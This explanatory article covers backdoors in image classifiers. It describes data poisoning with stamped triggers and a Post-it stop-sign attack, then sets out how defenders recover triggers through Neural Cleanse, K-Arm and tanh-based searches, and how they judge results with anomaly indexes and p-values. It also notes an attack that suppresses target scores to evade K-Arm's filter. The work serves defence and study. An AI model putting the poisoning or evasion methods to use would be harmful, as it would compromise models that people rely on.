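# Recovering backdoor triggers from a trained classifier, and how this relates to explaining predictions with input masks

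## What a backdoored classifier is and what an input mask explains

A backdoored classifier is an image classifier that behaves normally until a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in its input, and then outputs a class that an attacker chose in advance. The attacker builds this behaviour, the backdoor, into the model during training. Someone who later receives the model can look for the trigger through trigger inversion, a computer security method that uses optimisation to search for a small change that makes the model assign ordinary images to one class. Researchers in interpretability, the study of why models produce the outputs they do, run a similar search to explain predictions. They take one image and one prediction, look for the smallest part of the image that decides the prediction, and record that part in an array called a mask.

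### From pixels to class scores

An image classifier is a function that takes an image as a list of numbers and returns one score per class. The list has one brightness value per pixel, or three values per pixel if the image is in colour. The scores are usually probabilities that add up to 1, and the predicted class is the one with the highest score. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that researchers often use for first experiments, the input is 28 × 28 = 784 grey values and the output is ten probabilities, one for each digit.

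The function's weights, often millions of them, determine what it does, and training sets their values. Training requires correctly labeled images and a loss function, which measures how wrong an output is. Classifiers commonly use cross-entropy loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. The loss is about 0.01 when that probability is 0.99 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01. Gradient descent lowers the loss by computing which direction to move each weight, moving every weight slightly in its direction, and repeating.

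The same calculation works on the pixels. With the weights held fixed, one can pick any class, compute how each pixel would have to change to lower the loss on that class, and change the image a little at a time. This is gradient descent on the input, and both trigger inversion and mask explanations rely on it. It suits images particularly well. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, points out that one can differentiate an image classifier all the way back to its input, whereas a language model takes in discrete tokens, which cannot be changed in small steps.

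### How an attacker plants a backdoor

The best-known way to plant a backdoor is to tamper with the training data, which is generally called data poisoning. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced this method, and the US standards institute NIST (2025) lists it as the first backdoor poisoning attack. The attacker picks a trigger and a target class, stamps the trigger on a random share of the training images, and changes the labels of those images to the target class. The classifier then trains on both the stamped and untouched images.

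Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, describe the stamping with a mask $m$, an array as high and wide as the image, with a 1 wherever the trigger goes and a 0 everywhere else. If $x$ is the original image and $p$ the pattern, the stamped image $x'$ is

$$x'_{ij} = (1 - m_{ij})\,x_{ij} + m_{ij}\,p_{ij}$$

Pixel $(i,j)$ comes from the pattern where the mask is 1 and from the original image where it is 0.

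For example, in *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues planted backdoors in classifiers to test their method of trigger inversion. Their trigger was a white square in the bottom right corner of the image. On MNIST it measured 4 × 4, covering 16 of the 784 pixels. Images stamped with the square made up 10 to 20 per cent of the training data, depending on the task. If the target class is 4, the backdoored classifier should label a handwritten 7 as a 4 when the square is present and as a 7 otherwise.

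The attack success rate is the share of images from other classes that the backdoored model assigns to the target class once the trigger is added. Images of the target class are excluded because the model should assign them to that class anyway. On MNIST, the attack success rate was 99.90 per cent. The backdoored model also classified 98.54 per cent of clean images (correctly labelled images without a trigger) correctly, compared with 98.88 per cent for a model trained the same way but without stamped images. That difference amounts to 34 more errors on the 10,000 MNIST test images, and a user who received only the backdoored model would have no clean model to compare it with. Wang and colleagues repeated the attack on traffic signs and two collections of faces. The attack success rate stayed above 97 per cent on all three, and the largest loss of accuracy on clean images was 2.62 percentage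 points.

This crude method works well because the stamped images come from many different classes and have only the square and their new label in common. Tying the square to the target class is therefore an easy way to lower the loss on all of them. Doing so has almost no effect on the loss for clean images, where the square never appears. Gu and colleagues checked that the corner they used is dark in every clean MNIST image. A single bright pixel there was enough to plant the backdoor. Across all 90 pairings of a source digit with a different target digit, at most 0.09 per cent of the stamped images did not receive the attacker's label, and the error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. Some filters in the first layer of the digit models appeared to respond specifically to the trigger.

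They also planted a backdoor in a detector of US traffic signs, with a yellow square as the trigger. To test it on a real sign, they stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The model classified the stop sign as a speed-limit sign with 95 per cent confidence.

### What the defender has, and what the defender wants to know

The defender is whoever receives the model. Reese and colleagues explain that this person rarely has the training data because organisations buy models from vendors, download them from public repositories, or adapt models that somebody else trained, and see little or nothing of the original data. The usual assumptions about what the defender has are therefore modest. Wang and colleagues assume the defender has the trained model, a set of clean images for testing it, and enough computing power to run and modify it. The defender has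 no image that carries the trigger and does not know what the trigger looks like or which class is the target.

Trigger inversion by gradient descent needs the model's weights, so a defender who can only send images to a remote service and read its answers cannot use it in this form. Wang and colleagues ran their main experiments with the training images, which a typical defender would not have, but they report that test images worked about as well. It is therefore reasonable to assume that the defender has only test images, at least for the models they tried.

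Measuring accuracy does not help the defender, because the backdoor stays inactive on the clean test images. The defender must instead examine the model or watch its inputs, which involves three separate questions that are easy to confuse.

- Does the model contain a backdoor? This is a yes-or-no question about a set of weights, and a defender can ask it before putting the model to use.
- Does this input carry a trigger? This is a question about a single image, and it usually comes up while the model is in service. Guo and colleagues note that the answer then has to come fast, for instance in a self-driving car.
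- What is the trigger? Here the answer is a pattern and a place in the image, together with the target class.

Answering one of these questions does not necessarily answer the others. Reese and colleagues describe detectors that look for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model on any images. Such a detector may correctly flag a model without showing the defender what activates the backdoor. Trigger inversion first produces a candidate trigger for every class, then uses the candidates to judge whether the model contains a backdoor. The candidate it returns, called the recovered trigger, may differ from the pattern the attacker used. A mask explanation starts from one image and one prediction, so it best fits the question about a single input.

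### Triggers, adversarial examples and adversarial patches

An attacker without access to training can still make a classifier go wrong by using an adversarial example. This is an image altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, to change the model's output. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, describe the usual procedure: choose a target class, then run gradient descent on the pixels to raise the probability of that class, while keeping each pixel within a small fixed distance of its original value. Gu and colleagues call adversarial inputs bugs in non-malicious models, which is apt because nobody put the weakness there. Wang and colleagues distinguish adversarial examples from backdoors by noting that an adversarial alteration is made for one image and fails on others, while the same backdoor trigger works on any image.

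That distinction holds for ordinary adversarial examples but not for adversarial patches, which Brown and colleagues describe. An adversarial patch is a small picture that pushes many different images towards one class, on a model that nobody has tampered with. They made one by running gradient descent on the patch alone. At each step they pasted it into training images at random places, sizes and angles, and adjusted it to raise the average log-probability of the target class. Because the average covers many images, the patch cannot depend on the content of any one of them. They printed the result as a sticker. VGG16, a standard image classifier, labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97 per cent confidence. With the sticker also on the table, the label was "toaster", with 99 per cent confidence.

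From the outside, an adversarial patch is hard to tell from a backdoor. In *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020) compare the patch to a "ghost" backdoor that exists in a clean model, but they note two differences. An attacker who plants a backdoor can choose any trigger, such as a Post-it note or a pair of glasses, whereas the look of an adversarial patch depends on the model and is set by the optimisation. A trigger also usually succeeds more often, especially when the attacker wants one specific class.

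Size also seems to matter. Brown and colleagues observe that a patch must be much larger than a change made for one image if it has to work on every image, in any position and on a model the attacker has not seen. For comparison, they cite a result in which changing a single pixel fooled a classifier on most of the 32 × 32 images tested, when the attacker could tailor the change to each image and accept any wrong class. The white square of Wang and colleagues is as general as a patch but covers only 16 pixels, because the model was trained to respond to it. Trigger inversion tries to exploit this difference by treating a very small change that works on every image as suspicious.

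A patch that causes strong misclassification does not prove that a model has a backdoor, because an ordinary adversarial weakness or poor training can also be the cause. Reese and colleagues report that false alarms were a major problem throughout their programme. They also found natural triggers, which are patterns that cause a model to assign many inputs to one class although nobody planted them. Models can learn such shortcuts from unbalanced training data, and they give the example of a dataset in which cows always stand on grass.

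### Attribution and masks

Attribution means identifying which parts of an input are responsible for an output. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, 2019) divides most attribution methods into two families. The first traces the output back through the network to the pixels, much as training traces the loss back to the weights, and produces a saliency map, an image in which important regions are bright. These methods are fast, but it is less clear what a bright region means. The paper cites findings that some of them produce the same map regardless of which output is being explained, or even of the network's weights, so such a map can hardly explain a particular prediction.

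The other family changes the input and records how the output changes. For example, one can cover a dog's face and check whether the score for "dog" falls. The meaning of such a test is clear, but there are far too many possible changes to try them all. Even if each pixel of an MNIST digit could only be kept or covered, there would be 2 to the power of 784 combinations. *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2017) instead searches for a mask by gradient descent. This is possible because the mask can take any value between 0 and 1, so a pixel can be partly replaced. The resulting mask explains the prediction by marking either the smallest region whose removal destroys it (a deletion mask) or the smallest region that is enough to sustain it (a preservation mask). For an image that the model classified as chocolate sauce, the decisive region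 was the spoon.

Removing a region means putting something else in its place, since a classifier needs a number for every pixel. That something is the fill, and Fong and Vedaldi considered a constant colour, random noise and a blurred copy of the image. With a fill in place of the pattern $p$, the formula for stamping a trigger also describes covering a region with a constant or with noise. (Their own convention is the reverse of the one in that formula: a mask value of 1 means that the pixel stays.)

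The search also needs a measure of "smallest". The L1 norm of a mask, or mask norm, is the sum of its values, since none are negative. For the white square it is 16. The mask norm ignores shape, so sixteen single pixels scattered over the image score the same as one solid square. Total variation, which in its simplest form adds up the absolute differences between neighbouring mask values, is 16 for a solid 4 × 4 square away from the image border but 64 for sixteen isolated pixels. Adding it to what the search minimises therefore favours compact, smooth regions over scattered dots.

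Trigger inversion and mask explanation thus both look for a small region that controls the output, by running gradient descent on a mask while the weights stay fixed. If the backdoored digit model classifies a 7 with the white square in its corner as a "4", a good explanation should identify the square as the region responsible. The defender has no such image, so trigger inversion has to find both the region and the pattern that goes into it from clean images alone. The two searches also run into a similar problem. Fong and Vedaldi found that a mask optimised without further precautions tends to settle on odd fine structures that disrupt the network, much as an adversarial example does, and that reveal little about how it handles normal images.

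## How to search for the smallest trigger for each class

The defender does not know which class a backdoor targets, so Neural Cleanse (Wang et al., 2019) tests every class. For each one, it searches for the smallest change that makes the classifier assign clean images from all the other classes to that class. A class that needs a far smaller change than the others is suspect, and that change is the recovered trigger.

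### Why a backdoor brings the target class closer

Wang and colleagues picture a classifier as dividing the space of images into regions, one for each class. In their simplified drawing, the images lie along a line, with class A at one end and classes B and C further along. In a clean model, an image of class C must move far along the line before the model assigns it to A, so a single change that moves every image to A must be large. A backdoor with target class A adds a second direction, which represents how much of the trigger is present. In that direction, every image of B and C is close to the border with A, wherever it lies on the original line, so the backdoor creates a shortcut to A.

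The shortcut implies a bound. Write $|T_t|$ for the size of a trigger with target class $t$, and $\delta_{\forall \to t}$ for the size of the smallest change that makes the model assign every image to $t$. Stamping the trigger on an image is one such change, so the smallest one cannot be larger:

$$\delta_{\forall \to t} \le |T_t|$$

For the digit model with the 4 × 4 white square, the smallest change that turns every digit into the target digit should therefore have a mask norm of at most 16. (The bound is exact only for a trigger that never fails.)

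Detection also needs a second inequality, and this one does not follow from the definitions:

$$|T_t| \ll \min_{i \ne t} \delta_{\forall \to i}$$

The trigger has to be much smaller than the smallest change that would send all images to any other class. This assumes that attackers keep triggers small, which they have reason to do because large ones are easier to notice. It also assumes that the classifier's classes are far enough apart that no small pattern happens to move all images into one of them. An attacker can violate the first assumption by deliberately using a large trigger. The second fails if the classifier has a natural trigger, which is a small pattern that has this effect even though no attacker planted it.

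The bound applies to the smallest possible trigger, but gradient descent may not find it. The search can return a trigger larger than the one the attacker planted, and the target class then no longer stands out.

### The formula and the objective

To search for a trigger, one needs a description of triggers that gradient descent can adjust. Wang and colleagues use the stamping formula from the previous section, with $\Delta$ for the pattern and an index $c$ for the colour channel:

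$$x'_{ijc} = (1 - m_{ij})\,x_{ijc} + m_{ij}\,\Delta_{ijc}$$

The pattern has a separate value for each pixel and channel. The mask has one value per pixel, which applies to all the channels. For example, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white, a fairly dark pixel might have $x = 0.2$. If the pattern is white there ($\Delta = 1$) and the mask value is 0.75, the new pixel is one quarter original and three quarters pattern, which gives 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.8.

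An attacker who sticks a solid square on an image uses only the mask values 0 and 1. The search can still find such solid triggers, but it allows any value from 0 to 1 so that gradient descent can adjust the mask in small steps. In the example, raising $m$ by 0.01 raises the pixel by 0.008, since the pattern is 0.8 brighter than the original. The model's gradient at that pixel then shows whether making it slightly brighter moves the prediction toward or away from the target class.

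The search then minimises the following quantity over the mask and the pattern, with the model's weights fixed:

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\; \ell\big(y_t, f(x')\big) + \lambda\,|m| \qquad \text{for } x \in X$$

Here $f$ is the model, $X$ is the set of clean images, and $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss used in training, but with the candidate class $y_t$ in place of the correct one. The first term is small when the model confidently assigns the stamped images to $y_t$. The second term is the mask norm multiplied by a weight $\lambda$.

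This objective uses a single mask and a single pattern for all the images in $X$, as an adversarial patch does, so the search cannot exploit the content of any one image. It penalises only the mask, not the pattern. Since the change to a pixel is $m(\Delta - x)$, a given change incurs the smallest penalty when the pattern's colour is far from the original and the mask value is low.

The weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly the search penalizes mask size. The search keeps a mask value only if lowering it would raise the cross-entropy by more than it would reduce the penalty. A very small $\lambda$ gives a pattern that works on nearly every image but may cover much of it, while a very large $\lambda$ shrinks the mask to nothing and leaves the images in their original classes. A fixed $\lambda$ would also balance mask size against success rate differently for each class, making the masks hard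 to compare. Wang and colleagues therefore adjust $\lambda$ during the search so that the pattern moves more than 99 per cent of the clean images into the candidate class. In effect, they raise $\lambda$ while the success rate is above this threshold and lower it when the rate drops below. They found that detection was not sensitive to the exact threshold.

Because of this adjustment, the success rate of a recovered trigger barely helps to identify a real target class, so any evidence of a backdoor has to come from the trigger's size. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026), which applied Neural Cleanse to classifiers built on the image-and-text model CLIP, reports success rates above 99 per cent for clean and backdoored classes alike. In one backdoored model, the trigger for the true target class had a success rate of 99.34 per cent, slightly lower than for the other classes. Its mask had a norm of about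 575, which was more than 19,000 below the norms of the other classes' masks.

### The procedure

Put together, the search runs as follows.

1. Pick a class $t$ and treat it as the target. Collect clean images of the other classes.
2. Start from a random mask and a random pattern.
3. Stamp the current mask and pattern on a batch of the images, run the model, and compute the objective.
4. Move the mask and the pattern a small step in the direction that lowers the objective. Leave the weights alone.
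5. Check how many stamped images the model assigns to $t$. Raise $\lambda$ if the share is above 99 per cent and lower it if the share is below.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the mask stops shrinking. Keep the smallest mask that met the threshold, together with its pattern.
7. Go back to step 1 with the next class, until every class has a recovered trigger and a mask norm.
8. Look for a class whose mask norm is abnormally small, which Neural Cleanse does with the anomaly index.

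Step 7 is necessary because the defender does not know which class the attacker chose, and because a mask norm means little without others to compare it with. A norm of 15 would be suspicious if the norms for the other classes were 60, but not if they were 20.

### What comes back

Wang and colleagues knew the triggers in their six test models, so they could compare each trigger with what the search recovered. The planted white square is the trigger in the first four models below. The last two are face recognition models from the creators of the Trojan Attack, a different way of planting a backdoor.

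| Model | Mask norm of the attacker's trigger | Mask norm of the recovered trigger | Recovered as a share of original |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 16 | 12.00 | 75% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 16 | 14.71 | 92% |
| YouTube Face | 25 | 22.79 | 91% |
| PubFig (faces) | 576 | 171.11 | 30% |
| Trojan Square (faces) | 3,481 | 311.24 | 9% |
| Trojan Watermark (faces) | 3,598 | 574.24 | 16% |

All six recovered triggers are smaller than the originals, as the bound allows, and work at least as well, with success rates above 97.5 per cent compared with above 97.0 per cent for the originals. This is expected because the search optimises directly for success, while the attacker picked a white square without optimising it.

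The penalty on the mask explains most of the shrinkage. Suppose three quarters of the square is enough to make the digit model predict the target class. The remaining pixels then barely lower the cross-entropy, but each still adds $\lambda$ to the loss, so the search removes them. A large trigger probably has more pixels that can be removed. For the 24 × 24 pixel PubFig square, less than a third of the original mask norm was enough.

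The second reason Wang and colleagues give is that a model may never learn the exact shape and colour of its trigger. Training rewards the model for responding to the square, which it can do by responding to something slightly different. The pattern that activates the backdoor most efficiently would then differ slightly from the one the attacker used. This would account for the many non-white pixels in the triggers recovered from the three models that work on colour images. In all four models with a planted white square, the recovered trigger still appeared in the bottom right corner, where the square had been.

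In the two Trojan Attack models, the recovered triggers appeared in different parts of the image from the originals, looked different, and were about eleven and six times smaller. Wang and colleagues trace this to the way the attack works. The attacker selects particular neurons (units inside the network) and designs a trigger that activates them strongly, rather than starting from an arbitrary pattern. Tying those neurons to the target class also affects other neurons, so a range of patterns can set off the backdoor. The search looks for the smallest such pattern, so it returns one much smaller than the attacker's trigger, which covers 7 per cent of the image.

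So a recovered trigger can correctly identify the target class without looking much like what the attacker would put in front of a camera. A defender could use the first four, roughly, to search security footage for the sticker, but not the last two.

### Cost, and how to spend less on the wrong classes

In their report on TrojAI, a US intelligence programme, Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the competitive rounds, but also computationally intensive. The computation comes from step 7, and nearly all of it is spent on classes that no attacker has targeted. On YouTube Face, which has 1,283 classes, Wang and colleagues needed an average of 14.6 seconds per class on one graphics card, or 5.2 hours in total. For more complicated models, such as the Trojan Attack ones with 2,622 classes, a full scan could take up to 17 days.

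They save time by stopping the first search early. Gradient descent finds a rough solution within a few iterations and spends the rest refining it, so the classes can be roughly ranked long before the search ends. After each iteration, they rank the classes by mask norm and compare the 100 smallest with those from the previous iteration. After about ten iterations, roughly 80 of the 100 stay the same from one iteration to the next. They stop once the overlap has remained above 50 for ten iterations, then run the full search on the top 100, adding 100 randomly chosen classes to estimate what mask norms are typical. The first stage took 35 minutes and the second 44, for a total of 1.3 hours, 75 per cent less than the full scan. The true target class was among the top 100 and stood out as clearly as in the full scan, with an anomaly index of 3.92 compared with 3.91.

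Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization*, tested early selection on thousands of models from TrojAI and found that it often discards the true target class. In one model with 14 classes, they kept the five with the smallest masks after ten steps, which eliminated the target class because its mask was still larger than most of the others. In another model, the target class's mask remained larger than many others until the fifth round. Across the first four rounds of the TrojAI competition, they correctly classified only 58 per cent of models on average using early selection. About half the models contained a backdoor, so guessing would have been right about 50 per cent of the time.

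Finding a backdoor that works only on images of one class takes many more searches, because the defender has to search every pair of source and target class. With 23 classes, this adds 506 searches to the 23 general ones, and with 1,000 classes it adds nearly a million.

Shen and colleagues borrow a solution from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts. The gambler should mostly play the machine that has done best so far, but has to keep trying the others in case one of them is better. In their method, K-Arm, each "arm" is a candidate target class or a pair of classes. One round on an arm means searching until the mask is smaller than before and still sends more than 99 per cent of the images to the target, or giving up after ten passes over the images. Every arm first gets two warm-up rounds. After that, the scheduler picks one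 arm at a time. With probability 0.3 it picks at random, and otherwise it picks the arm with the highest score:

$$A(l) = \frac{\|M_1(l)\|_1 - \|M(l)\|_1}{t(l)} + \frac{\beta}{\|M(l)\|_1}$$

$M_1(l)$ is the first mask that worked for arm $l$, $M(l)$ is the current one, $t(l)$ is the time spent on the arm, and $\beta$ is 100,000. The first term is the speed at which the mask has been shrinking. The paper prints this difference with the opposite sign, but it also explains that fast shrinking should raise the score, which requires the sign given here. The second term rewards masks that are already small. It is 50 for a mask norm of 2,000 and 500 for a norm of 200, so speed matters more at the start and size matters more later.

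The first term is used because a clean class may quickly yield a fairly small mask that then stops shrinking, whereas the mask of a true target class keeps shrinking. In samples of 100 backdoored models from each of the four rounds, the true target had the smallest mask in only 60 to 70 per cent of models after the warm-up, but in around 90 per cent by the end. In the rest, the true target never had the smallest mask, and better scheduling alone does not seem to help.

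The warm-up takes a lot of computation when there are many arms, so Shen and colleagues add a quick filter before it. Stamped training images carry the target label but keep the features of their original classes, so the model tends to learn a weak link between those features and the target class. As a result, it scores that class somewhat higher even on clean images. When looking for a backdoor that works on all classes, they keep a class only if its score ranks in the top quarter for at least 65 per cent of the clean images. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, this left about 20 candidates.

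K-Arm is much faster than Neural Cleanse. In the first round of the competition, where models had only five classes, Neural Cleanse took 624 seconds per model and K-Arm took 276. In the next three rounds, Neural Cleanse took more than 30,000 seconds per model, while K-Arm took about 1,770 on average, or about 140 with the filter. On 14 ImageNet models, half of them with a backdoor that works on all classes, the average fell from 221,000 seconds (61 hours) to 224. Reese and colleagues put the reduction in scanning time at 62 to 99 per cent compared with well-known earlier methods.

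An attacker who knows about the filter can train the model to suppress the target class's score on clean images. Shen and colleagues tried this on ten models. At one strength of suppression, detection fell from 100 to 70 per cent and the models' ordinary accuracy fell from 80 to 71 per cent. At ten times that strength, detection fell to 40 per cent and accuracy to 66 per cent. The attack works, but a buyer would probably notice such a large loss of accuracy.

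Surprisingly, K-Arm was also more accurate than the exhaustive search, at 90 per cent against 72 in the first round. Shen and colleagues explain that the exhaustive search optimises every class to the end, and in clean classes this turns up small natural triggers that look like backdoors. Their best results in later rounds, around 90 per cent, also depended on an extra check for these natural triggers.

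### Images, starting points and the depth of the network

Two defenders using the same objective can recover different triggers for the same class, partly because they may have different numbers of clean images. Wang and colleagues repeated their experiments with half of the test images, and all six backdoored models still stood out from their clean counterparts. But half of the MNIST test set is 5,000 images, and many defenders have far fewer. The TrojAI organisers, for example, supplied between 2 and 50 per class.

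A trigger recovered from only a few images may not work on others. In *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning*, Tao, Shen and colleagues ran the Neural Cleanse search on a clean ImageNet model, using 50 photographs of loggerhead turtles as inputs and kangaroo as the target class. They required 90 per cent success on those 50 photographs, but the recovered trigger worked on only 28 per cent of turtle photographs not used in the search. It had overfitted to the original 50. Using 100 photographs generally gave better results, so a defender who can get more images should use them. A success rate measured on the images used in the search should carry little weight.

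The result also depends on the starting point, because the search begins from random values and can end at different triggers. To get reliable sizes, Tao and colleagues ran the search three times for each pair of classes and kept the smallest result. Their improved method, run ten times on the same pair, returned triggers of 38.7 pixels on average, with a standard deviation of 5.1. That spread is harmless if the target class needs 15 pixels and the others need 60, but not if the gap is narrow. The success threshold also affects the mask's size. A search that has to reach 99 per cent will usually need a larger mask than one that may stop at 90, so mask norms from studies with different thresholds are not comparable.

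The search's success also depends on the network's architecture, which the defender cannot choose. In *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) reran the original Neural Cleanse code on four larger architectures, with a small plain trigger that covered 3.5 per cent of the image. The backdoors worked on more than 99 per cent of stamped images, so the shortcut existed in these models, but the recovered triggers resembled the originals less and less as the networks became deeper. The number of weights does not explain this, since the 152-layer network had fewer than the 19-layer one. Qiu and colleagues suggest, as a possible reason, that deeper networks extract more abstract features, which would make it harder to work back to the pixels.

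### Searching without a mask

Tao and colleagues trace one difficulty to the formula, which requires the search to optimise the product of the mask and the pattern. The gradient for the pattern at a pixel is proportional to the mask value there, so at a mask value of 0.01 the pattern gets one hundredth of the gradient it would get at 1 and hardly changes. When the pattern matches the image at a pixel, changing the mask there has no effect, so the mask's gradient is zero even if a different colour would make the pixel useful. A poor value of either one can therefore keep the other from improving. They plotted the loss around a solution and found several separate dips where gradient descent can get stuck.

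The resulting mask often has faint values spread over much of the image. In a clean model for CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 colour photographs, a search for a trigger that turns planes into dogs produced a mask that touched 725 of the 1,024 pixels, many with values below 0.1. The trigger worked on 66 per cent of the test images. The faint values contributed to this success rate, which began to fall quickly at around 150 pixels when the faintest pixels were removed step by step.

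Their alternative drops the mask and gives each colour value two adjustable numbers, $b_p$ for brightening and $b_n$ for darkening. On a scale from 0 to 1, the new value is

$$x' = \text{clip}\Big(x + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(b_p) + 1\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(b_n) + 1\big)\Big)$$

where "clip" cuts off anything outside the permitted range. The function tanh has the shape of a stretched S, so the expression $\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(b) + 1)$ rises from 0 to 1 and is nearly flat at both ends. It is 0.0025 at $b = -3$, 0.5 at $b = 0$ and 0.9975 at $b = 3$. A wide range of values of $b$ thus means practically no change, and a pixel can settle there. In place of the mask norm, the penalty adds up similar tanh expressions over all the pixels, with a gentler slope, counting only the largest of the three colour channels.

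The search uses separate numbers for brightening and darkening because a single signed number would put "no change" at $b = 0$. Tanh is steepest there, so gradient descent would keep stepping over it. When Tao and colleagues tested both versions on planes and dogs, the search changed about 39 pixels with two numbers and all 1,024 with one.

On the turtles and kangaroos, the new search changed 822 pixels instead of about 27,000 and worked on 70 per cent of unseen turtles instead of 28 per cent. Over eight pairs of ImageNet classes, the average success rate rose from 42 to 62 per cent, and the search was 2.15 times faster. On CIFAR-10, the average success rate over all pairs rose from 66 to 78 per cent.

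Neural Cleanse minimises the mask norm, not the number of changed pixels, so the trigger sizes need to be compared with care. In the mask norm, 100 pixels at 0.1 count the same as ten at full strength. Tao and colleagues also report sizes by each method's own measure for a clean CIFAR-10 model. The average mask norm from Neural Cleanse was 53, and the average number of changed pixels from their method was 44, which is a modest improvement. The gap in success rate nearly disappeared when they added small random rotations and rescalings to the search, with both methods reaching about 80 per cent on unseen turtles for each of four target classes.

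The number of pixels is the right measure of size for a physical sticker, because nobody can print a faint haze over a whole scene. In two backdoored TrojAI models, the new search reduced the recovered trigger from 381 pixels to 86 and from 616 to 351. But detection accuracy changed little when Tao and colleagues added the search to K-Arm and scanned 300 models with patch triggers. It stayed at 85 per cent in the second round of the competition, rose from 91 to 92 in the third and from 87 to 89 in the fourth. A better search also finds smaller triggers for clean classes, so a detector that compares sizes benefits only if the target class's trigger shrinks more than the others.

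## How to decide whether a small trigger means a backdoor

Trigger inversion returns a trigger for every class, even when the model is clean, so the defender has to decide how much smaller than the others a trigger must be to count as evidence of a backdoor.

### The anomaly index

Neural Cleanse makes this decision with the anomaly index, which measures how far a class's mask norm lies from the median of all classes. The unit of distance is based on the median absolute deviation (MAD). To get the MAD, one takes the distance of each mask norm from the median and finds the median of those distances. For a class with mask norm $s$,

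$$\text{anomaly index} = \frac{|s - \text{median}|}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}$$

Wang and colleagues flag a class as a target if its index is above 2 and its mask norm is below the median. (An unusually large norm only means that the class is hard to reach.)

Suppose the masks recovered for a digit classifier's ten classes have norms of 12, 70, 74, 78, 80, 83, 85, 88, 92 and 95. The median is 81.5. The sorted distances from it are 1.5, 1.5, 3.5, 3.5, 6.5, 7.5, 10.5, 11.5, 13.5 and 69.5, so the MAD is 7. The class with a norm of 12 has an index of 69.5 / (1.4826 × 7), or about 6.7, and is flagged. The class with a norm of 70 has an index of only 1.1.

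The mean and standard deviation would separate the first class less clearly. Its value of 12 pulls the mean down to 75.7 and raises the standard deviation to 23.7, so the class is only 2.7 standard deviations below the mean. One extreme value hardly changes the median or the MAD. Both would fail if the attacker targeted half the classes or more, but Wang and colleagues assume that most classes are not targets.

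The factor 1.4826 makes the index comparable to a number of standard deviations, because the MAD of a normal distribution is its standard deviation divided by 1.4826. About 95 per cent of normally distributed values lie within two standard deviations of the mean, so Wang and colleagues conclude that a class with an index above 2 is an outlier with more than 95 per cent probability. That probability is too high for models with many classes. If the mask norms were normally distributed, 2.3 per cent of them would lie more than two standard deviations below the mean, and a clean model with 1,283 classes would have about 29 flagged by chance. Their clean YouTube Face model had none, so its mask norms were evidently not normally distributed. The threshold of 2 is a rule of thumb, and its false alarm rate has to be measured in experiments.

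A mask norm cannot fall below 0, so a small trigger's index cannot exceed the median divided by 1.4826 times the MAD. If the median is 60 and the MAD is 25, even a class with a mask norm of 0 scores only 1.6, so the test cannot detect a backdoor in a model whose other classes vary that much.

With two classes, it can never detect one. Qiu and colleagues prove this in a few lines. If the mask norms are $t_1$ and $t_2$, with $t_1$ the smaller, the median is halfway between them. Both norms lie $(t_2 - t_1)/2$ from the median, so the MAD is $(t_2 - t_1)/2$ as well. The two cancel and leave

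$$\text{anomaly index} = \frac{1}{1.4826} \approx 0.67$$

With two classes, the anomaly index is the same for norms of 10 and 1,000 as for norms of 59 and 60. With three classes, a modest difference can instead produce a high index. Norms of 50, 60 and 62 give a MAD of 2 and an index of 3.4 for the first class, because the other two norms are close together.

### A test with a chosen false alarm rate

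An alternative is to ask how likely a clean model would be to produce a trigger as small as the smallest one found. *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (2019) answers this with an order-statistic p-value, so called because it concerns the largest of a set of numbers. *L-RED* (2020) has the simplest version, with one trigger per class:

1. Take the reciprocal of each trigger's size, so that the smallest trigger gives the largest number, $r_{\max}$.
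2. Leave out $r_{\max}$ and fit a probability distribution to the rest. The usual choice is a Gamma distribution, which covers only positive numbers and has a long tail to the right.
3. Use the fitted distribution to find $G(r_{\max})$, the probability that a single clean class gives a value no larger than $r_{\max}$.
4. With $K$ classes, compute $p = 1 - G(r_{\max})^K$, and report a backdoor if $p$ is below a chosen threshold such as 0.05.

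The exponent corrects for the number of classes. Suppose that one clean class in a hundred would have a trigger as small as the smallest one found, so $G(r_{\max})$ is 0.99. With 10 classes, $p$ is about 0.10. With 1,000 classes, it is almost 1, because a clean model with that many classes would nearly always have at least one trigger that small. For the ten mask norms above, the smallest norm, 12, has a reciprocal of 0.083, and the other reciprocals lie between 0.011 and 0.014, so $p$ is practically zero.

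If the fitted distribution is right, a threshold of 0.05 wrongly flags 5 per cent of clean models. Fitting it accurately enough is hard when there are many classes. With 1,283 classes, $p$ falls below 0.05 only if $G(r_{\max})$ exceeds 0.99996, and a curve fitted to about a thousand values is not very reliable that far into its tail.

The 2019 paper searches for a trigger for each pair of source and target classes, giving $K(K-1)$ triggers. A backdoor that works on several source classes produces several small triggers with the same target. Including these in the fit would make small triggers look normal, so the paper leaves out the $K-1$ largest reciprocals, the most that one target class can account for. Some of the excluded values may belong to clean pairs, so the paper treats the rest as samples from only the part of the distribution below a cut-off.

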